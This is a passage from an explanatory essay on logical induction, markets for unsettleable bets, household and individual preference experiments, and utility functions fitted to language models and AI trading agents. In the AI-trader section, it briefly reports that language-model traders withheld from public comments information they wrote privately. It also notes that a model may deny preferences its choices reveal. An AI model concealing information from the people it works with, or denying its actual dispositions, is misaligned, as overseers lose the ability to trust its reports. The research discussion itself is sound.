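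The algorithm also can't direct its computation towards the questions that matter, so it can't help decide whether a digit of pi is worth computing.

### An agent with one decision to make

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers two programs that can read each other's code and are about to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two FairBots do cooperate. But an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate before it finds a proof either way. Levine suggests logical induction as one precise way to make that estimate.

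The theorems don't support this confidence for a single game. "This opponent will cooperate" is one sentence, and its price on the day of the game could be anything. The theorems would help an agent that met an endless series of opponents, all written by one efficient program, and eventually saw how each game turned out. An agent with only one game to play might do better to run the opponent's code and see what it does, another approach Levine describes.

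Getting every sentence right would require logical omniscience, so it is fairer to compare a method with the best trader in a market. The total score of a market of 100 equally wealthy Kelly bettors is never more than about 4.6 worse than the best trader's. This guarantee doesn't help much with a single decision, because the market could lose the whole 4.6 in the first round by giving a probability of 1% to something the best trader was rightly sure would happen. But an agent with 1,000 decisions to make knows that its average shortfall will be at most about 0.0046 per decision, whereas logical induction provides no comparable figure.

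The limit theorems are more useful for ruling out methods. If a series of theorems is easy to list but the proofs always arrive late, a reasoner that prices every sentence at zero until it finds a proof will be wrong about the newest theorem every day, however long it runs, because it never learns from the proofs it has already found.

### Bets that never settle

Proofs settle the bets in logical induction, but some sentences never get a proof or a refutation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, look for a way to bet on them. A share in "Bob will die" can pay a dollar when Bob dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay a dollar immediately, and the owner must return it if Bob dies.

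Neither arrangement works for "there is a largest pair of twin primes" (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). Finding a larger pair doesn't refute the claim, because that pair might be the last, and a long search that finds none doesn't confirm it. A mathematician might find a proof, but if only a proof can settle the bet, traders are betting on whether the claim is provable rather than whether it is true.

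If we instead valued the share each day by checking only the numbers up to that day's date, a share in a false sentence could stay at a dollar forever. One example is the false claim that some number is at least as large as every other number. On day 100, the number 100 is at least as large as every number checked so far, and the same thing happens each day, so the share is always valued at a dollar. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once sentences can contain four alternating layers of "there is" and "for all", no computable rule can make the value of every share approach a dollar if its sentence is true and zero if it is false.

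Their solution turns each share into a game adapted from the work of the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The owner of a share in "there is a number with property F" can swap it for a share in "at least one of these numbers has property F", for any finite set of numbers they choose. The owner of a share in "every number has property F" must accept a similar swap, but the opponent chooses the set. The swaps continue until the remaining statement can be settled by calculation.

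Suppose you own a share in the claim that some number is at least as large as every other. You choose the numbers from 1 to 1,000, the opponent replies with 1,001, and your share is worthless. If the claim were instead that there is a largest pair of twin primes, you would name some pairs and the opponent would have to find a larger one. You would win if the opponent couldn't find one, even if one existed.

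The price therefore measures what the players can find, which may differ from the probability that the sentence is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept this and relate it to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that showing something exists means being able to construct it.

Logical induction does partly relate "7 has property F" to "some number has property F", although they also criticise it for not doing so. The first sentence provably implies the second, so its limiting price can't be higher. But the second can have a limiting price above zero even when the limiting price is zero for every particular number. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, the limiting price of "there is a proof of a contradiction with at most $n$ symbols" is zero for every $n$, but the limiting price of "there is a proof of a contradiction" is above zero, because that sentence can't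 be disproved in arithmetic. In the game, a share in the latter sentence would be worthless, since its owner could never produce the proof.

They also object that logical induction takes a formal theory for granted, when a market ought to explain why we trust the theory. Logical inductors can partly do this for other theories, but they always take their own axioms as given. An inductor for arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction of any computable length from a consistent theory, even one stronger than arithmetic. Given a list of inconsistent theories that is easy to compute, it also learns to distrust them before anyone finds the contradictions.

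### Can one market withstand every trader?

Svozil (2026) proves in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* that for every trading program that always returns an exact position, there is a computable series of prices on which it never makes an overall profit. The price falls whenever the program owns shares and rises whenever it is short, meaning it has sold borrowed shares. Suppose a program owns one share, then is short one share, then holds no position. With price changes of 10%, the price goes from 100 to 90, then 99, then 108.9, so the program loses 10 and then 9.

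Svozil's theorem builds a different market for each trader, whereas logical induction needs one market that withstands all efficient traders at once. As Svozil points out, no series of prices can make everyone lose, because someone who always owns shares and someone who always sells them short can't both lose on the same price change. The theorem doesn't conflict with logical induction, which can use a single market because it allows traders to make bounded profits.

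A second result of Svozil's is closer to the case of a logical inductor. If a known program generates prices that change every day, a trader can calculate each change in advance and profit every time. A logical inductor's prices also come from a program, and a trader with enough computing time can run it.

Suppose a trader has enough computing time to run the inductor's program and find out prices in advance. It can then bet on the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise, the sentence is false and the trader sells one. Either way, it makes at least 50 cents. If it waits for each bet to settle before making another, it never risks more than 50 cents, and its profits grow without limit. Every computable market can therefore be exploited by some computable trader, which is why the criterion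 has to be restricted to efficient traders. It doesn't protect a reasoner against an opponent with much more computing time.

### Is the market essential?

Wentworth claimed in 2019 that markets are universal for logical induction, meaning that any logical inductor can be described as a market. In a weak sense, any list of prices can be described this way. If a trader with an unlimited account buys any sentence that costs less than its listed price and sells any that costs more, the market will trade at the listed prices. So, as with committees, it is no surprise that some market exists. The logical induction criterion adds that this trader will never lose an unlimited amount to an efficient opponent whose own risk is limited.

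Prices can satisfy the logical induction criterion however they are computed, so getting a new logical inductor doesn't always require running another market. For example, we can start with a logical inductor for arithmetic and a sentence B that arithmetic can't refute. For every sentence A, we divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B and cap the result at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the new prices form a logical inductor for arithmetic with B as an extra axiom.

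The criterion might not need bets either. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one that passes every suitable statistical test or, equivalently, as one on which no suitable betting strategy can make unlimited gains. If someone found a similar way to restate the logical induction criterion, tests that good probabilities have to pass would replace the traders. The market would still be a good way to find such probabilities, but a reasoner could meet the criterion without containing anything like a trader.

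### What would change the verdict

Logical induction is a good standard for judging reasoning about logic, but so far it is a poor way to do that reasoning. A useful bound on how quickly some algorithm learns would change that. The bound would have to be for a particular algorithm, because the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain an algorithm's behavior over any finite number of days.

Levine asks a similar question about FairBot, which is how long its proofs have to be before two copies cooperate. An explicit answer would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". For logical induction, the budget would be the number of mistakes a reasoner makes before it learns a pattern, given the length of the program that generates the pattern and the time before each proof arrives.

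The existing algorithm's limit on a trader's profit doubles with each step down the list. In a Kelly market where each trader starts with half the wealth of the one before, the corresponding limit on the market's shortfall rises by only about 0.7 per step. If someone proved a similar bound for an algorithm that could run on a real computer and handle sentences whose proofs arrive late, an agent with a few thousand decisions to make would have good reason to use that algorithm. A proof that every such algorithm must sometimes wait an astronomical number of days would show that the problem is inherently difficult.

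## Do people, households and neural networks behave like collections of agents?

A couple clearly contains two agents, so households are a good place to test whether a collection of agents behaves differently from a single utility maximiser. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) found that couples respond to prices in a way that a single utility maximiser wouldn't.

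### Couples and single people

A utility function forces a certain symmetry on a shopper. Suppose the price of coffee rises by ten cents a kilo, and the shopper gets just enough extra money to afford what they were buying before. They respond by buying 30 grams more tea. If tea had gone up by ten cents a kilo instead, with the same kind of compensation, they would have had to buy 30 grams more coffee. Economists put these responses in a table, the Slutsky matrix, where $S_{ij}$ is the change in purchases of good $i$ when the price of good $j$ rises. For anyone who maximises a single utility function, $S_{ij} = S_{ji}$ for every pair of goods. (The rule is exact only for very small price changes.)

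Browning and Chiappori assumed only that couples are efficient, meaning that their spending is Pareto-optimal. Such a couple maximises a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, like the merged agents discussed earlier. If the weights never changed, the couple would shop like one person and pass the symmetry test. But prices can affect the weights. A rise in rents, for example, may weaken the bargaining position of the partner who would find it harder to live alone. The couple's responses are then

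$$S_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij} + u_i v_j,$$

where $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the response with the weights held fixed, which is symmetric. The term $v_j$ is how far the price of good $j$ moves the weights, and $u_i$ is how far a move in the weights changes purchases of good $i$.

The extra term can break the symmetry only in a limited way, because prices have to act through a single number, the balance of influence between the two decision-makers. Suppose that when Alice gains influence, the couple buys two more peppers for every mushroom it gives up. It must do this whether her influence grew because rents changed or because bus fares did. In matrix terms, the extra term has rank one. With three decision-makers, two separate weights can change, so the rank can be two. A test for two decision-makers needs at least five goods, because with fewer the rank-one condition holds automatically.

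Browning and Chiappori applied both conditions to a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. Single people's purchases were consistent with symmetry. Couples' purchases violated it but were consistent with the weaker condition. Couples' purchases also depended on which partner received the income, which shouldn't matter if a couple has one utility function and cares only about the total.

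The single people are an important control because they should have failed the test too if the equations described everyone's shopping poorly. But passing a statistical test is weaker evidence than failing one, since noisy data can hide a violation. The method also treats many similar couples as one couple facing different prices, so differences in taste between couples could distort the result.

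Later studies looked for other influences on who gets their way. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, worked out what researchers can test using "distribution factors", such as divorce laws and each partner's share of the income, which affect the partners' influence but not their tastes or total budget. In an efficient couple, all such factors must change purchases in the same proportions. If a higher income share for Alice adds 40 dollars to spending on peppers and 20 to spending on books, a new divorce law that adds 20 to spending on peppers must add 10 to spending on books.

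An earlier study of French households also rejected the single utility function without rejecting efficiency. In the late 1970s, the British government replaced a child tax allowance, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a payment to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's after the change.

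But some households aren't even efficient. In Burkina Faso, husbands and wives often farm separate plots. In 1996, the economist Christopher Udry compared plots where members of the same household grew the same crop in the same year. The women's plots got less labour and fertiliser and had lower yields, so the household could have grown more by moving some of both from the men's plots to the women's. Udry estimated that misallocation within households reduced output by about 6%.

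The Canadian couples resemble Critch's merged machine, whose weights shift. The farming households are closer to Ngo's example of a marriage in which each spouse is responsible for some decisions and the couple accepts some waste. In both cases, a single fixed utility function for the household gives the wrong predictions.

### Gaps in one person's preferences

We can't list the subagents within one person beforehand, so researchers have instead looked for gaps in people's preferences, which a veto committee would produce but a single utility function wouldn't. These gaps are hard to distinguish from indifference.

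Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people a choice between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. Participants won 15 euros if a ball of their own colour came out. Over 21 choices, the number of red balls in the first urn fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five. The second urn's mixture was fixed but unknown to participants. They could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

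Suppose someone's winning colour is red, and they consider the unknown urn exactly as good as a known urn with 45 red balls. They should take the known urn when it has 50 red balls and the unknown urn when the known one has 40, so they can be indifferent at most once. About half the participants chose "indifferent" more than once. Hardly anyone did so when the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from carelessness or from failing to notice small differences.

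People might also choose the random device because they like randomising, much as Garrabrant's group prefers a coin toss to either of its results. Cettolin and Riedl therefore designed a further experiment to separate the two explanations (*Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, 2019). Among the people whose choices broke the standard pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising. The rest fitted both explanations. This suggests that roughly a quarter of all participants had incomplete preferences that a taste for randomising couldn't explain.

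Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let participants report indecision separately from indifference. Participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, while another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how to rank them.

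An algorithm used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and then chose a gamble for them in a new question. It ignored "don't know" answers, so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess might mislead the algorithm. Of the 639 participants, 39% answered "don't know" at least once, and those who did used it in about 3.3 of their 50 comparisons on average. The most any participant used it was 17 times. "Don't know" made up only about 3% of all answers.

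These gaps seem to come mostly from tastes. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% had gaps, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers stated the probability in another version, about as many people had gaps. A set of utility functions with one shared probability therefore fits these people better than one utility function with a set of probabilities.

The same people also answered every question with only the first two options, and these answers violated transitivity much more often. Incompleteness and indifference explained about a third of those violations. Across the two versions, 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference. Some reversals may be mistakes, but people reversed themselves most often on the questions where others tended to say they didn't know.

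Other experiments also found gaps in people's preferences. In *Are preferences incomplete?*, people chose among menus of lotteries, and some kept their options open at a small cost. Two thirds of those whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could choose several items from a menu, but anyone who chose everything got a random item. A utility maximiser would therefore choose everything only if all the items were equally good. One of three models, two of which allow incomplete preferences, described nearly 60% of the participants well.

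For simple gambles, a single utility function is a good approximation, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge, but 76% of people had gaps in their preferences when the gambles were more complicated and ambiguous. The veto committee may not be the right replacement, though. It allows gaps, but its strict preferences can't form a cycle, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incomplete and intransitive preferences together in its participants' choices. According to the paper, a model that allows both is possible in principle, but nobody has yet tested one in the form that economists normally use for risk and uncertainty.

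### One value signal or two?

Researchers can look for subagents directly with brain scans. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Some regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the rewards was available immediately. Parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose the later reward. The researchers proposed that an impatient system and a patient one value rewards separately. If they are right, the two systems would act as subagents, and people would give in to temptation when the impatient one prevailed.

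In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested whether the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex belong to an impatient subagent. They offered people 20 dollars immediately or a larger amount after a delay of up to six months, and used each person's choices to estimate how much they valued the delayed money. An impatient person might value 40 dollars in 100 days at 20 dollars today, and a patient person at 32. If the two regions belonged to an impatient subagent, their response to delayed money should have fallen faster with delay than the person's own valuation. Instead, the response matched the person's valuation in both patient and impatient people.

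Most later evidence favours Kable and Glimcher on this point. A 2013 review by Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Kable combined 206 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the value of many kinds of reward. But a single value signal doesn't rule out a collection of agents. Several processes could compete elsewhere in the brain and produce one value for each option, just as the Kelly market has a single price even if a hundred traders disagree about it.

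A 2010 experiment by Bernd Figner and colleagues suggests that more than one process is involved. They used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were didn't change. This is good evidence that something besides the valuation affects the choice. It doesn't show that the disrupted region has goals of its own, because the region might only help people act on valuations made elsewhere.

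The brain may not have a value signal of the kind economists need. In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may learn directly which action to take, without first scoring the options on a common scale. Brain activity could still rise and fall with value, because value is related to attention, effort and the likelihood of choosing an option. Researchers have therefore moved from debating whether there are one or two systems to debating how valuation and control interact, and whether the brain calculates anything like a utility.

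### An ant colony that chooses better than an ant

Even perfectly consistent choices don't show that a single agent made them. Rock ants prefer nests that are dark inside and have small entrances. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave ants a choice between a darker nest with a larger entrance and a brighter nest with a smaller one. They then added a decoy, a third nest clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other.

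Adding a decoy shouldn't change a utility maximiser's choice between the original nests. It changed the choices of single ants but not those of whole colonies. A single ant has to visit the nests and compare them. In a colony, many ants visit only one or two nests, and they recruit nestmates more readily to nests that seem better. The colony moves to the first nest to gather enough ants, so it can choose without any ant comparing all the options.

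An observer who saw only the nest choices would probably describe the colony as the single agent and each ant as the muddled committee.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a utility function can describe a language model's choices. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

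They then gave each outcome an average utility, $m$, and a variance, $v$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict how often a model will choose outcome 1 over outcome 2, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}.$$

The predicted frequency is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, then $z$ is 1, and the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

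The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the chance of a cycle was below 1%. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

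This is strong evidence that the models' answers aren't random. It is weaker evidence for a single utility maximiser, because the design hides most of the behaviour that would reveal a collection of agents. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but "I don't know" isn't an available answer. When Nielsen and Rigotti took that option away from people, the gaps in people's preferences turned into choices that looked like preferences. A 50/50 split is also ambiguous. A model that always answers "A" gets exactly 50% once the researchers average over both orders of the options, so it looks indifferent.

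The questions also never tell the model that it already has one of the outcomes. Someone who only asked Wentworth's pizza committee to choose from scratch would never see a veto. A better test would be to tell the model that it has one outcome, offer to swap it for the other, and then repeat the offer in reverse with small improvements.

Critics have also found that the preferences a model expresses depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that the preferences of leading models were highly unstable across formats. Zhuojun Gu and colleagues found the same year that a minor change to a prompt could often reverse a model's choice. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the model may deny having such preferences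 if asked directly.

People's preferences can depend on the question too. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes systematic differences between what people choose and the amounts they say would make two options equally good. According to the paper, a researcher can still model preferences as complete by considering only one way of asking. The fitted utilities may therefore describe how a model makes forced choices, and showing that they also govern its other behaviour takes further evidence.

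It is also unclear whose utilities these are. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 different political figures and groups, and obtained a different set of utilities for each. A single network can therefore produce many utility functions, and the default one may belong to the character the model usually plays. They also found that larger models' utilities are more alike, and suggest that this is because their training texts overlap. Some of the consistency could then come from learning what most people say they prefer.

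Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity while it processes the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So the information is present in the network, but a probe can't show that the network uses it to choose. The probe could also be detecting the combined result of several competing processes, like a market price.

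### When AI agents trade with each other

Researchers can also start with a collection of AI agents and ask whether it behaves like one well-informed agent. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three language models different pieces of information and let them bet on a company's profits. The outcome of the bet depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Together the models always had enough information to determine it, so a single agent with all their information would have priced the bet perfectly.

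The traders each had 1,000 pounds, took turns, and could trade immediately with an automated market maker. The prompt included how much each possible trade would move the price, so they didn't have to calculate it. Galanis tested four versions of the problem in 1,772 markets, using eight models in twelve teams.

| Version | What each trader knows | The bet pays if | True facts | Median probability given to the right answer |
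|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All three | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | The first two | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All three | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All three | 0.5 |

In the easy version, the first trader knows that one fact is true, so the chance that at least one of the other two is true is 75%, and the trader moves the price to 75 cents. The second trader infers from the price that the first fact is true, knows that the second is true, and moves the price to a dollar. In the hard version, the price should go from 25 cents to 50 cents, and then to a dollar when the third trader works out what the other two know.

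In the very hard version, each trader knows every fact except their own. The first trader sees two true facts and doesn't know the third, so the right price is 50 cents. The second trader also sees two true facts and leaves the price there. The third trader sees two true facts as well, but can learn from the second trader's inaction. If the third fact were false, the second trader would have seen one true fact and one false one. It would have known from the 50-cent price that the first trader hadn't seen two false facts, so the second fact had to be true. That would make exactly two facts true, and the second trader would have raised the price to a dollar. Since it didn't, the third fact must be true, and the bet is worthless.

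The median market stayed at 50 cents, as we would expect if the third trader missed this inference. People also struggle with such puzzles, and usually manage no more than two steps of reasoning about one another. The averages across all versions were much worse than the medians, mainly because some markets strongly favored the wrong answer. Teams of more capable models made this error less often.

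In some markets, the traders could post public comments. Honest comments would have solved every version, but allowing comments didn't significantly improve accuracy. Traders usually withheld much of what they wrote in their private notes. Telling them to plan ahead or giving them more rounds didn't significantly help either. A further 1,728 markets, in which the traders read a summary of the earlier results, were no more accurate.

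In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones in the three easier versions. In the very hard version they failed about as often, but their prices were more likely to end near 50 cents than near the wrong answer.

Galanis's experiment shows that a small market can do much worse than a single agent with the same information when its traders have to work out what the others know. These failures aren't evidence against the markets of Garrabrant and colleagues or Baum and Durdanovic, which rely on many rounds in which bad traders lose their money and influence. Galanis's traders had at most three turns each, and bad ones stayed in the market.

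### From behaviour to parts

We knew who the agents were among the couples, the farmers and the AI traders before looking at their choices. In a brain or a trained network, we have to infer the agents, and choices alone aren't enough evidence because, as we saw earlier, a committee can be constructed to match any finite set of acyclic preferences. An agent that can be described as a committee may still lack some properties of a real one. For example, two real subagents might sign a contract to fill a gap in their joint preferences, but if the gap comes from one person's uncertainty, there are no subagents to make a contract.

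Some gaps in preferences don't produce vetoes. Suppose someone can't rank a music job against an accounting job and treats any small bonus as a reason to switch. They would swap music for accounting plus a dollar, then accounting for music plus another dollar. They end up back in the music job with two more dollars, and have done nothing wrong. A veto committee whose members care much more about the jobs than about a dollar would refuse both swaps.

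Finding two signals inside an agent wouldn't show that it contains two subagents. A single maximiser that likes both pepperoni and mushrooms also needs to detect each topping, and its pepperoni signal is just an input to one utility function. To count as a subagent, the part that responds to pepperoni should favour the same things across many kinds of decision, and disrupting it should change the agent's choices in the direction you would expect from that part's supposed goals.

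Interventions could also show how the parts combine. Suppose a researcher finds separate pepperoni and mushroom signals in a network and strengthens the pepperoni signal. If the network adds the two signals together, a large enough boost will make it give up a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. If the mushroom part has a veto, no boost to the pepperoni signal will make it switch. OpenAI's experiments with persona features come closest to this test. The researchers made a model behave better or worse by adjusting internal features linked to particular personas, but they didn't test whether two personas bargain or veto each other's choices.

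If an agent contains a market, its parts should also gain influence by predicting well. When Carol's forecasts come true, she gains wealth, and her opinion counts for more in the next bet. A researcher who had identified two competing parts of a network could let one of them predict well on a series of questions, then check whether it gained influence over an unrelated decision, such as which pizza to order. An agent with one set of beliefs might learn to trust a good source of predictions more, but it would have no reason to adopt that source's tastes. A gain in influence over the pizza order would therefore be hard to explain without something like a market or Critch's shifting weights.
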